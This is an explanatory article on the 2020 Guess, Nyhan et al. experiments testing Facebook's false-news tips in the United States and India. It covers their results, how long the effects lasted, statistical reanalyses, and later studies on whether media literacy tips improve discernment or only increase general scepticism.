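# The 2020 study by Guess, Nyhan and colleagues of Facebook's tips for spotting false news in the United States and India

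## Facebook's tips and how the study tested them

Digital media literacy is the skills people need to judge what they come across online. Schools, governments and technology companies promote it as a remedy for false news but rarely measure whether it works. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", almost certainly the most widely distributed lesson of this kind, in three survey experiments, one in the United States and two in India. Their paper, *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, appeared in the journal PNAS. The tips made people better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones in the US survey and in an online survey of mostly well-educated Indians, but had no detectable effect in face-to-face interviews in rural Uttar Pradesh.

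The seven authors contributed equally. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had already studied the audience for false news in the 2016 US election with Andrew Guess of Princeton and Jason Reifler of Exeter. The other four authors were Michael Lerner (University of Michigan), Benjamin Lyons (University of Utah), Jacob Montgomery (Washington University in St. Louis) and Neelanjan Sircar (Ashoka University in India).

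### Where the tips came from

Facebook released the tips in April 2017, while critics were still faulting it for false stories that circulated before the 2016 election. Mosseri (2017), then the company's vice president for News Feed, announced them in *A New Educational Tool Against Misinformation*. Facebook had consulted First Draft, a nonprofit that works on standards in online reporting. For a few days, it placed a box linking to the tips at the top of the feed in 14 countries. Users had to click the box to read the full advice, and many probably scrolled past.

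The company also bought full-page newspaper advertisements in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Mexico and India. The German ones ran in *Bild*, *Die Welt* and other large papers within days of the launch, according to Darrow (2017, *Facebook Takes Out Ads Combating Fake News in Germany*). The Indian ones came later, starting on 21 September in English and regional dailies, according to Roy Choudhury (2017, *Facebook gives 10 tips to spot fake news in latest print campaign*).

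WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, adapted the idea for India in July 2018, after mobs had lynched more than 20 people in two months over false rumours of child kidnapping, many of which had spread through the app. In newspaper advertisements, WhatsApp told readers, among other things, that a message is not true just because they have received it many times, according to AFP's *WhatsApp offers tips to spot fake news after India murders* (2018). The Quint lists other advice from the campaign, such as noticing when a message has been forwarded and thinking twice about anything meant to provoke anger or fear.

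### The advice and the case for it

Sulleyman (2017) reprinted all ten of Facebook's tips in *Here is Facebook's guide to fake news*. Facebook warned readers about headlines in capitals with exclamation points, and said that a shocking claim that sounds unbelievable probably is. It also told them to look for web addresses that nearly copy a known site's, misspellings, clumsy layout, dates that make no sense, and genuine photographs taken out of context. If no other outlet has the story, that counts against it, and readers should also consider whether it is a joke.

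People don't research every story in their feed, so they rely on quick impressions, such as how easy a claim is to take in, and those impressions often mislead them. Guess and colleagues tested the tips because they thought a few simple rules could replace these impressions. A reader who has learned to distrust sensational headlines can do so without extra time or research.

Some of the tips, such as searching for the origin of a photograph or checking an author's sources, require research that few people would do in the middle of a survey. The experiments therefore mostly tested the tips that a reader can apply at a glance.

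Guess, Nyhan and colleagues were unsure whether the tips would work. Earlier research had found that media literacy lessons could make people think more critically, but most of it concerned health behaviour offline, and it was unclear whether the benefit would carry over to contested political claims. People also rely heavily on whether a story feels familiar or suits their political side, and a page of advice might not change that habit.

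Their last doubt was about the method, because professional fact-checkers don't judge a headline by searching it for flaws. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by what they found there, while the fact-checkers scanned it quickly and opened new tabs to see what others said about it. One task compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small splinter group with an official-looking logo and a bland "About" page. Every fact-checker rated the Academy's site more reliable, but most of the students chose the splinter group's. Facebook's tips advise readers to check the "About" section of an unfamiliar organisation, which would not have helped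 here.

### What the authors set out to learn

They stated three hypotheses in advance:

1. The tips reduce belief in false headlines.
2. The tips increase belief in mainstream headlines.
3. The tips improve discernment, the ability to tell the two apart.

The researchers also asked three questions without firm expectations about the answers: whether any effect would last for several weeks, whether the tips would work only on stories that a person's politics already inclined them to reject, and whether people would change what they said they would share or what they went on to read. Only the US survey collected the data needed to answer the third question.

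Respondents rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). In the study, a person's discernment was their average rating of mainstream headlines minus their average rating of false ones. For example, someone who rated four mainstream headlines 3, 3, 2 and 2, and two false ones 2 and 1, would have averages of 2.5 and 1.5 and a discernment of 1.0.

Suppose the tips simply make her more suspicious, and every average drops by 0.4. She believes less false news, which fits the first hypothesis, but her discernment is still 1.0, so she is no better at telling the headlines apart. If her false average drops by 0.4 and her mainstream average by 0.1, discernment rises to 1.3. The third hypothesis then holds, but the second fails because she trusts mainstream news slightly less than before. Discernment can therefore improve while belief in mainstream news falls,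 so interpreting a change in discernment requires the ratings of both kinds of headline.

### The three samples

Each survey had two waves. Respondents saw the tips (or didn't) in the first, and the researchers questioned them again about three weeks later.

| | United States, online | India, online | India, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 4,907 people, 20 November to 27 December 2018 | 3,273 people, 17 April to 1 May 2019 | 3,744 people, 13 April to 2 May 2019 |
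| Second wave | 4,283 people, 14 December 2018 to 3 January 2019 | 1,369 people, 13 to 19 May 2019 | 2,695 people, 7 to 19 May 2019 |
| Recruitment | YouGov panel, matched and weighted to resemble the US population | Hindi speakers from Mechanical Turk and a commercial survey panel | Random draw from the voter rolls of four constituencies in Uttar Pradesh |
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| Median age | 50 | 30 | 37 |
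| WhatsApp users | – | 90% | 11% |

The American fieldwork followed the 2018 midterm elections, and the Indian fieldwork coincided with the 2019 general election, so political news was plentiful in both countries. The researchers chose the two countries for their differences, describing the United States as the richest and India as the poorest, by income per head, of the large, long-established democracies.

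The study's two Indian surveys reached very different groups of people. The online respondents were volunteers from survey panels and were far more educated than most Indians. The face-to-face respondents lived in Barabanki, Bahraich, Domariyaganj and Shrawasti, in one of India's poorest regions. The researchers chose these constituencies partly for their religious polarisation, which they expected to increase the demand for rumours. Interviewers from the polling firm Morsel read the survey aloud because many people there cannot read well. A gap between the two surveys' results could therefore come from the difference in respondents or in how they were interviewed.

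About 87% of the US respondents and 72% of the face-to-face respondents returned for the second wave, but only 42% of the Indian online sample did. The smaller number of respondents alone would make it harder to detect a weaker but lasting effect in that last group.

### What respondents saw and did

The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see the tips or not, with an even chance of each. Those selected in the United States read Facebook's ten tips word for word, in batches of three, three and four. Those selected in India got six tips, in two batches of three, adapted from Facebook's and WhatsApp's Indian campaigns. The researchers shortened the wording where they could and cut references to features such as web addresses, which don't make sense when an interviewer reads the tips aloud.

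Respondents who saw the tips answered questions about them after each batch. Online respondents had up to three tries to answer correctly, and face-to-face respondents had one. Everyone then rated headlines, including the people who had seen no tips. The researchers never told anyone to apply the advice to the ratings, but the connection was fairly easy to guess because one task came directly after the other.

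Every headline had appeared on a news site or circulated on Facebook or WhatsApp within six months of the survey. (The University of Exeter's press release, *Giving people "digital literacy" tips can help them spot dubious information online*, wrongly calls them mock headlines.) Each of the false headlines had been rated false by at least one fact-checking organisation.

The US set had 16 headlines: eight mainstream, four false and four "hyperpartisan", meaning technically factual but slanted to deceive. Half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Four of the mainstream headlines came from prominent outlets, which more than four in ten Americans recognise, and four from less familiar ones. In the first wave, respondents rated eight headlines: four mainstream, two false and two hyperpartisan. In the second, they rated all 16, including the eight they had already seen. Each headline appeared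 as a Facebook preview with its photograph and the site's web domain, so respondents had details to check using the tips.

Respondents in India had less information about each headline than those in the United States. The online survey showed headlines as plain text, and interviewers read them aloud in the face-to-face survey. The first wave used six true and six false headlines, and the second used a new set of six true and ten false ones. Some appealed to supporters of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), some appealed to its opponents, and others were about Pakistan or relations between Hindus and Muslims, subjects on which false rumours were common at the time.

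Because some headlines are easier to believe than others, the main statistical models used a separate baseline for each headline and measured how far the tips moved ratings from it.

### Two ways of measuring the effect

The study reports most of its results in two forms. The first, the intent-to-treat (ITT) effect, compares everyone assigned to see the tips with everyone who was not, whether or not they paid attention. It is the more trustworthy of the two because only chance determined who was in each group.

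The estimated average effect understates how much the tips help people who absorb them, because it includes people who clicked through without reading. Guess, Nyhan and colleagues counted respondents as having taken in the tips if they answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try. In the United States 66% did so, compared with 28% in the Indian online survey and 24% in the Indian face-to-face survey.

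Comparing these people directly with the group that saw no tips would be misleading. In the United States they were older, more educated and more interested in politics than those who failed the questions, and might have rated headlines differently anyway. The way round this is a division:

effect on those who took in the tips ≈ effect of assignment ÷ share who took them in

If half of a group takes in the tips and rates false headlines 0.4 lower on average as a result, while the other half doesn't change, the average for the whole group falls by 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by one half, the share who took in the tips, gives the 0.4 effect on those people. The article calls this the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). With the shares above, the ATT is about 1.5 times the effect of assignment in the US survey, 3.6 times in the Indian online survey and 4.2 times in the face-to-face one.

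The division assumes that the tips had no effect on people who did not pass. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), calls this assumption the exclusion restriction, and it seems doubtful here. Someone who got one answer wrong at the first attempt still saw every tip and may well have learned from most of them. The division would credit that person's improvement to the people who passed, making the effect on them look too large. Guess and colleagues argue that their estimates are more likely too small, because some people passed by lucky guessing and others already knew the advice. Both arguments have some merit, and they matter more for the Indian figures because the multiplier is so big. The division cannot turn a null result into a positive one, because, as EGAP points out, if the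 effect of assignment is zero, the estimated effect on those who passed is zero too.

### Preregistration and funding

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plans for both countries with the same network, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. They disclosed two departures from the plans. First, they added US estimates for people who took in the tips, to match the Indian analysis. Second, they dropped Indian respondents who said they mostly or always gave joking or insincere answers. These respondents made up 7 to 8% of the online sample in each wave and under 1% of the other sample. The main first-wave results hold when they are included.

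Facebook helped pay for the Indian study, which is an obvious concern because the study tested Facebook's own advice. The researchers state that the company and its employees had no part in designing, conducting or analysing it. They also thank a Facebook grant programme that named Guess and Nyhan among its winners in January 2019. According to Facebook's *Integrity Foundational research awards* (2019), the grants were unrestricted gifts and recipients got no company data. The Democracy Fund and the European Research Council also supported the work. The researchers put their data and code in a public archive, so others can check the numbers.

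## What the three survey experiments found

Immediately after reading the tips, Americans and Indians surveyed online rated both kinds of headline lower, but they lowered their ratings of false headlines more. In rural Uttar Pradesh the ratings barely changed. The table shows the effect of being assigned to read the tips in the first wave, in points on the four-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically be off by chance. An effect more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

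| | False headlines | Mainstream headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | −0.196 (0.020) | −0.046 (0.017) | +0.146 (0.024) |
| India, online | −0.126 (0.026) | −0.071 (0.025) | +0.063 (0.025) |
| India, face to face | about −0.01 | about 0.00 | about +0.01 |

Guess and colleagues found no reliable effects in the face-to-face survey. The figures in the bottom row are the online effects plus the differences they report between the two Indian surveys. Discernment doesn't exactly equal the gap between the first two columns because the researchers calculated it from each person's averages, not headline by headline.

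The first and third hypotheses held in two of the three samples. The second, that the tips would increase belief in mainstream news, held in none.

A drop of 0.196 is about the same as one rating in five falling by one step, say from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate". The tips lowered ratings of the hyperpartisan US headlines almost as much, by 0.176. How much distrust those slanted stories deserve is debatable, and the discernment score leaves them out.

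The researchers found no consistent evidence in any of the surveys that the tips worked mainly on stories favouring the other political side. In the United States they compared, for example, how Democrats rated pro-Democrat and pro-Republican stories. In India they compared people who liked the BJP more than any other party with people who preferred another party. These results don't show that a story's fit with the reader's politics makes no difference, although the researchers say so in their conclusion.

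### How big the improvement was

In the abstract, Guess, Nyhan and colleagues describe the US result as a 26.5% improvement in discernment. Without the tips, Americans rated mainstream headlines about 0.55 points higher than false ones. The tips widened that gap by 0.146 points, or 26.5%, to roughly 0.70. The largest possible gap on this scale is 3 points, so the percentage looks impressive partly because people were not very good at the task without the tips. If the original gap had been 1 point, the same gain would have been an improvement of under 15%.

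In the Indian online sample, the original gap was about 0.36 points. The gain of 0.063 points was an increase of 17.5% according to the abstract, or 17.3% according to the body of the article.

In the United States, 32% of those who had not seen the tips rated a false headline somewhat or very accurate, compared with 24% of those assigned to see them. (The article gives the difference as 7 points, presumably because of rounding.) So the tips prevented about a quarter of the mistakes. In the Indian online survey, the share who believed false headlines fell from 49% to 44%, and the share who believed mainstream headlines fell from 63% to 60%.

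The equivalent US figures for mainstream headlines appear to be mislabeled. According to the paper's text, 57% of people without the tips and 55% of people with them rated these headlines *inaccurate*. That would mean the tips raised belief in mainstream news, but the average ratings show a fall. The accompanying chart plots the share who found headlines somewhat or very accurate, so 57% and 55% are almost certainly the shares who believed them. The gap between belief in mainstream and false headlines also supports this reading. In the Indian online survey, a gap of 0.36 points in average ratings went with a gap of 14 percentage points in belief. The US ratings gap was larger, so the belief gap should be too. With 32% believing the false headlines, the gap is 25 points if 57% believed the mainstream ones, but only 11 if 57% disbelieved them.

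Guess and colleagues compared the tips with two measures tested in an earlier experiment. Facebook's first labels, which marked individual articles as disputed by fact-checkers, had lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.236, and a general warning about false news had lowered them by 0.079. The tips did nearly as well as the labels, which is a good result for advice that doesn't identify particular stories as false. The researchers also compared their results with other randomised tests of media literacy lessons. The US effect on false headlines was the largest so far, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the effect in the Indian online survey was 0.11.

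People read much more mainstream news than false news, so even a slight loss of trust in mainstream headlines could do more harm than good. To test this, the researchers combined their results with records of the websites that some US respondents visited. They calculated that people would judge 64.6% of the stories they came across correctly with the tips and 62.9% without them. With the tips, 4.9% of everything people read would be dubious stories that they believed, compared with 6.1% without them. This projected benefit, which the experiment did not observe, is partly because the tips reduced trust in mainstream headlines mainly when they came from little-known outlets, which Americans seldom read.

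### The effect on people who took in the tips

The next table gives the original estimates for people who took in the tips, judged by a perfect first try at the comprehension questions.

| | Share who took in the tips | False headlines | Mainstream headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 66% | −0.299 | −0.071 | +0.223 |
| India, online | 28% | −0.470 | −0.259 | +0.221 |
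| India, face to face | 24% | none detectable | none detectable | none detectable |

On these estimates, the tips improved discernment as much for Indians who absorbed them as for Americans who did, but the Indian estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 0.088 compared with 0.035 for the American one. The two groups' discernment also improved in different ways. The Indians became far more sceptical of headlines in general, and their belief in mainstream headlines fell by more than half as much as their belief in false ones. The share of them who believed false headlines fell by about 19 percentage points.

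In the Indian online sample, people who took in the tips were more likely to be young, male, Hindu, high-caste and college-educated, and to use WhatsApp. In the United States, they leaned somewhat more Republican and were less inclined to believe in conspiracies. Before the survey, they had visited false news sites slightly more often than the others (0.35 visits on average compared with 0.18), so they were not simply people who already avoided false news, although the difference in visits could be due to chance.

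Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed the first-wave US data and concluded that the test of whether people had taken in the tips was too strict. The survey asked three questions, about misleading web addresses, misspellings and whether other trusted sources report the same story. About 82% of the people who saw the tips got any given question right the first time, but only 66% got all three.

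Some of those who failed probably understood the tips but got one question wrong. If 84% of people understood the tips and answered each question correctly 92% of the time, while the other 16% guessed and were right a third of the time, about 83% would get each question right and 66% would get all three right. The actual results were almost exactly the same.

Nakamura and Imai used people's answers to three questions to estimate the true share who took in the tips. Each answer is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns are enough to solve for seven unknowns: that share, and the chance of a correct answer to each question among those who took in the tips and those who didn't. They estimated the share at 83.6%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

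Both methods divide the effect of assignment by this share, so a larger share gives a smaller effect per person. Dividing 0.146 by 0.66 gives about 0.22, and dividing it by 0.836 gives about 0.17. Nakamura and Imai also adjust for age, gender, race and education, and their estimates are −0.233 for false headlines, −0.059 for mainstream ones and +0.169 for discernment.

The two statisticians' method has a weak point: it assumes that, among people with the same background who all took in the tips (or all didn't), answering one question correctly is unrelated to answering another correctly. But someone with a general knack for comprehension questions would do well on all three, which seems quite possible when the questions cover a single short text. They did test whether the questions distinguish people who took in the tips from people who didn't, and the result was reassuring, but that test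 relies on the same assumption.

Both methods are still valid only if the tips had no effect, on average, on people who didn't understand them. That is easier to accept when this group is an estimated 16% than when it is 34% and includes everyone who got a single answer wrong, so the lower figure of 0.169 is more believable than 0.223. Nakamura and Imai did not reanalyse the Indian data. The multiplier there is already much larger, and undercounting the people who understood the tips would inflate the result even more.

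### Three weeks later

The US improvement declined by about two-thirds between the two surveys, which were a median of 20 days apart. In the second survey, discernment was 0.050 points higher among people assigned to the tips (standard error 0.020), down from 0.146 in the first. The effect on false headlines shrank from −0.196 to −0.080, with 29% of people believing false headlines with the tips and 33% without. The tips no longer measurably reduced trust in mainstream headlines.

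In India, the researchers found no reliable effect on accuracy ratings in the second wave of either survey, after similar intervals. The surveys can't establish that the tips had a more lasting effect in the United States than in India.

Half of the second-wave headlines in the United States were repeats, while none were in India. Americans who had marked a story as false three weeks earlier, just after reading the tips, might have remembered that judgment rather than the advice. Indian respondents could do better only by applying the tips again to new headlines.

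The other is the low return rate in the Indian online survey, 42% against 87% in the United States. With 1,369 people instead of 3,273, the standard error for discernment would grow from 0.025 to roughly 0.039. Even if the first-wave gain of 0.063 had fully persisted, a survey of that size would probably have missed it. If the gain had shrunk by two-thirds, as in the United States, the survey would have had almost no chance of detecting it. The Indian online result is therefore compatible with complete decay, decay at the American rate, or no decay. The face-to-face survey can't show whether the effect faded, because it found none in the first wave.

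It is also unclear how much the American result proves about learning. According to *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, a later study of cancer news, improvements that last several weeks suggest that people learned something from the tips and weren't just briefly reminded to think about accuracy. That is plausible, but the repeated headlines weaken the argument, because a brief reminder could have changed someone's first judgment of a story, and that judgment could have lasted after the reminder wore off.

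### Why the tips had no detectable effect in rural Uttar Pradesh

The researchers compared the two Indian surveys directly, because finding an effect in one and none in the other doesn't by itself show that the tips worked better in the first. For false headlines, the effect was clearly weaker in the face-to-face survey, by 0.118 points (standard error 0.035). For mainstream headlines it was also weaker, by 0.072 points (standard error 0.035). For discernment, the difference was −0.057 (standard error 0.039), well within the range of chance.

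A rough calculation from these standard errors puts the rural effect on discernment between −0.05 and +0.06. The online improvement, 0.063, is right at the edge of that range. The surveys show that the tips made online Indians more sceptical and did not do the same for rural respondents, but they don't establish that the tips improved judgement more in one group than in the other.

The researchers suggest that rural respondents may have found the tips unfamiliar or hard to understand. Poor comprehension can't be the only explanation, because the pass rates in the two Indian surveys were similar, at 24% and 28%. If the rural respondents who passed had reacted as strongly as the online respondents who passed, the effect of assignment on false headlines would have been about −0.11, which would have been easy to detect in a survey of 3,744 people.

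Passing may have depended more on luck in the villages than online. The researchers found no significant differences between villagers who passed and those who failed, whereas online, the people who passed were better educated and knew more about politics. However, the researchers think few people could have guessed every answer.

Schooling is a more likely explanation, since most of the online sample had finished college and very few of the rural respondents had. To use a rule such as "be sceptical of shocking headlines", a person needs some idea of what ordinary political news sounds like. Badrinathan (2020) likewise found no average effect from an hour of in-person training in India, and linked this to low levels of education.

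Rural respondents also had little practice with online news. Only 11% used WhatsApp, and the tips are written for people who scroll past headlines from unknown sources every day. Brief measures of this kind mostly target urban people who are used to the internet, according to *Countering Misinformation*, a field experiment in Indian classrooms, and few organisations adapt them for communities that are mainly offline. Guess and colleagues found that the tips had similar effects on WhatsApp users in both Indian samples, which supports inexperience as an explanation. But the rural survey included only about 400 WhatsApp users, so the estimate for them is imprecise. These users probably also had more schooling than their neighbours, in which case the comparison can't separate the effect of experience with WhatsApp from that of education.

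The way interviewers delivered the survey may also have affected the results in the villages. A listener can't go back over a headline as a reader can, and some people may not like telling an interviewer that what she has just read out is untrue. Belief in the villages was high, at 62% for false headlines and 72% for mainstream ones. That would fit politeness toward the interviewer, but it would equally fit a population that seldom comes across false news online and has had little reason to become suspicious. Missing visual clues don't explain the difference between the villagers and the online Indians, because neither group had them.

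The two samples differed in all of these ways at once, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered most. Reading the tips and headlines aloud to educated WhatsApp users would be a simple way to test whether the delivery was the cause.

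## Later experiments on better judgement and general scepticism

In both surveys where the tips had an effect, they lowered belief in mainstream headlines as well as false ones. People who have learned to spot false news can give quite similar ratings to people who have only become more sceptical, and later researchers have put a lot of work into distinguishing the two. The evidence points to better judgement in the US survey, but the evidence for this is much weaker in the Indian online survey, where readers may mostly have become more sceptical.

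### Which headlines lost belief

Guess and colleagues found that, in the United States, the tips reduced belief far more in headlines that had seemed implausible to begin with than in plausible ones (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among mainstream headlines, the tips reduced belief in those from little-known outlets and seemed to raise it slightly in those from prominent ones.

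That is roughly what should happen if people apply the advice. But it also means the tips mostly strengthened doubts that readers already had, so they help only when those doubts are right. Readers will still tend to miss a false headline that sounds ordinary, and they will become more doubtful of a true but surprising story from a small local paper.

The Indian online survey had no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.09. Guess and colleagues suggest that respondents there became more sceptical of headlines in general. They may be right, but the estimate is imprecise. The first wave in India used only 12 headlines, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. The Indian respondents also had fewer clues about which headlines deserved suspicion.

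### How a stricter threshold can look like better judgement

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object to how most of this research measures success. Higham gives his own marking as an example. The average student essay got about 70% in Canada, where he started teaching, but about 62% is typical in Britain. After moving, he lowered his marks without changing his mind about which essays were good. People who have just read a page of warnings might lower their accuracy ratings in the same way.

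This doesn't cancel out when researchers subtract one average from the other, and signal detection theory explains why. In this theory, each headline leaves a reader with an impression of how true it is. True headlines seem truer on average than false ones, but the impressions overlap. The distance between the average impressions of true and false headlines, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and it measures the reader's ability to tell them apart. The reader believes any headline whose impression is above a threshold, and she can raise or lower that threshold without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones.

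Suppose the impressions average 0 for false headlines and 1 for true ones, so that d′ is 1. A reader with a threshold of 0 believes 84% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones, a gap of 34 points. If she raises her threshold to 0.5, she believes 69% and 31%, and the gap grows to 38 points, so her discernment score improves although her ability is the same. At a threshold of 1, she believes 50% and 16%, and the gap is back to 34. Becoming stricter therefore widens the gap until the threshold reaches the midpoint between the two averages, and narrows it after that.

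Average ratings can be distorted even more. Higham and colleagues modelled a seven-point scale, again with d′ fixed at 1. Stricter thresholds widened the difference between the average ratings of true and false headlines from 0.997 to 1.184. When the simulated readers used mostly 1s and 7s instead of the whole scale, the difference was 2.180. Higham and colleagues recommend measuring the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, which depends only on the order of the ratings. This measure varied by only 0.019 across their three examples.

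Higham and colleagues also found a real case of this in an experiment with *Bad News*, an online game meant to prepare players for the tricks of false news. Ratings of false posts fell more than ratings of true ones, which looked like better discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data from 1,216 players, their preferred measure of discernment had barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.83, a difference well within chance, but the players had become clearly stricter. Higham and colleagues didn't reanalyse the Facebook tips, but the tips produced the same pattern, with a small fall in ratings for true headlines and a larger one for false headlines.

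### Applying the test to the 2020 study

The published percentages are enough for a rough calculation. The two formulas are:

d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

threshold = −½ × [z(share of true headlines believed) + z(share of false headlines believed)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A threshold of 0 is at the midpoint, and a positive threshold means stricter readers. Each pair of percentages in the table gives belief in mainstream headlines, then in false ones. The third column gives the belief we would expect if people had become just as much stricter but no better at telling headlines apart.

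| | Without the tips | With the tips | If only the threshold had risen | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 57% and 32% | 55% and 24% | 51% and 27% | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| India, online | 63% and 49% | 60% and 44% | 59% and 45% | 0.36 → 0.40 | −0.15 → −0.05 |

Higham's objection is a good one in general, but it doesn't seem to account for the US result. The Americans did become stricter, but their threshold was already past the midpoint, so extra strictness alone would have narrowed the gap slightly, from 25 points to 24, whereas it grew to 31.

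In India, the rise in d′ is so small that rounding in the published percentages could have produced all of it. Indian readers clearly became more sceptical, and they may have become a little better at telling true headlines from false ones.

This calculation treats each group as one reader, assumes impressions of true and false headlines are equally spread out, and gives no margin of error. A reanalysis of the individual ratings would be more reliable.

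### Later tests of similar tips

The closest thing to a repeat of the US experiment is about cancer news, and is reported in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (2024). Lyons, who was also one of the 2020 study's seven authors, worked with King and Kaphingst. They showed one group Facebook's tips, another a set of health tips, and a third neither. YouGov surveyed 1,200 Americans in late 2023, and about half of them rated the accuracy of 12 accurate and six inaccurate headlines on the usual four-point scale.

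| | Belief in accurate headlines | Belief in inaccurate headlines | Effect on discernment (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 57% | 28% | – |
| Facebook's tips | 57% | 23% | +0.130 (0.075) |
| Health tips | 49% | 23% | −0.004 (0.070) |

In the experiment by Lyons and colleagues, the gain in discernment from Facebook's tips was almost as large as the 0.146 in the 2018 survey. But with only about 200 people in each group, the standard error was three times as big, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lyons and colleagues therefore report that the tips had no effect on accuracy ratings, which is too strong a conclusion. The experiment was too small to confirm the earlier result, but it doesn't contradict it.

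The health tips are a much clearer example of general scepticism. They came from a cancer nonprofit and warned readers about biased, overblown and amateur claims, sales pitches, and research that is "too early to be useful". People who read them believed fewer inaccurate headlines, but their belief in accurate ones fell by at least as much. By the same rough calculation as before, d′ rose from 0.76 to 0.92 with Facebook's tips and fell to 0.71 with the health tips. Lyons and colleagues suspect that the warning about early research made people doubt accurate headlines too, since many accurate cancer headlines are about promising early studies.

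Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) give the strongest warning about side effects in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested six interventions in the autumn of 2022 on 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation, tips modelled on Facebook's, or a new set of tips on recognising biased news. Participants then rated three true statements and two that the researchers invented.

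Hoes and colleagues say in their abstract that all the interventions made factual information less credible. In their detailed results, however, the Facebook-style tips had no statistically significant effect on belief in true statements in any of the three countries. These tips lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points in the United States but had no detectable effect on it in Poland or Hong Kong. The tips about bias made people more sceptical of true statements in the United States and Poland without measurably reducing belief in false ones.

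The Facebook-style tips didn't significantly improve discernment anywhere. This is the main evidence here against the 2020 result, but it isn't very strong. Each group had about 300 people, so the margin of error was more than three times as wide as in the 2018 survey, and a brief look at a social media post is a weaker lesson than reading tips in batches and answering questions about them. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, they detected none of the effects, but with groups this small they could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk by half.

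*Brief and Effective* (Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol, 2026) tested media literacy tips on a representative sample of adults in Slovakia, a highly polarised country, using real and fake news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The tips improved discernment by making fake news seem less trustworthy. People who already believed more COVID-19 and pro-Kremlin disinformation were worse at telling real news from fake, but the tips still helped when the researchers took those beliefs into account.

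*Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy" and the largest experiment on the general question, tested nine interventions under identical conditions on 33,233 Americans. A wide variety of interventions made people better at telling true headlines from false or misleading ones. This adds to the doubt about whether people learned Facebook's rules, since interventions that work through different psychological mechanisms can all help.

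### Teaching people what to trust

Nearly all of Facebook's tips give reasons to disbelieve something. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, tested whether tips could instead encourage people to trust reliable news. Their experiment with 3,919 Americans compared tips that encourage scepticism, tips that encourage trust, and a mixture of both.

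All three sets of tips improved discernment by similar amounts. The sceptical tips reduced acceptance of false news, the trust-building tips increased acceptance of true news, and the mixture did both. The trust-building tips also raised trust in traditional media. Facebook's tips had not raised belief in true news, but Altay and colleagues showed that tips written for that purpose can do so.

Altay and colleagues also varied how much of the news was true. The purely sceptical and purely trusting tips worked best when half the news was true, while the mixture worked best when 75% was true, the most realistic of the proportions they tried. The proportion matters because it determines how often a suspicious reader is wrong. In the 2018 US survey, the tips lowered belief in mainstream headlines by 2 points and in false ones by 8, so a reader would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than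 one headline in five was false. In the Indian online survey, the drops were 3 and 5 points, and nearly four headlines in ten would have to be false. Most people see a much smaller share of false headlines. Guess and colleagues' projection for American readers was more favourable because it accounted for which outlets they read.

A German trial from 2026, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, taught people to work as professional fact-checkers do, which none of these tips does. In a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults, some learned to check what others say about a source, some learned to search for evidence about a claim, and the rest were in a control group. Both lessons produced small improvements in discernment, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the control group, and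 the differences between them were no longer detectable. On average, checking sources lowered trust in untrustworthy outlets, and searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. This more demanding method didn't bring obviously larger or longer-lasting gains than a list of tips, but it seems to have avoided making people suspicious of everything.

### What the pooled evidence adds

How much these lessons can help depends on how well people judge news without them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries who had received no intervention. On average, they rated true news more than one standard deviation higher than false news, and true news was rated higher in 298 of the 303 results. They also made slightly bigger errors on true news than on false news, so they leaned towards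 doubt.

Pfänder and Altay conclude that most people already have the skills to spot false news, and that researchers should focus more on motivation and on getting people to accept true stories. This conflicts with Guess and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that poor digital media literacy is an important reason people believe misinformation.

Pfänder and Altay's description fits the 2020 study's American sample better than its Indian samples. Without the tips, Americans doubted mainstream headlines more often than they believed false ones. In both Indian surveys, believing false headlines was the more common mistake. General scepticism is a bigger worry for readers who already doubt too much, so it is a more serious side effect in the United States than in India.

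The choice of headlines also affects the results. Most of these experiments took their false headlines from fact-checkers, who may pick claims that are fairly easy to recognise as false. In three American papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. Discernment was lower in those papers, and people tended to believe too much. The 2020 study also used fact-checked falsehoods, so the tips might work less well on false news that people see before anyone has checked it.

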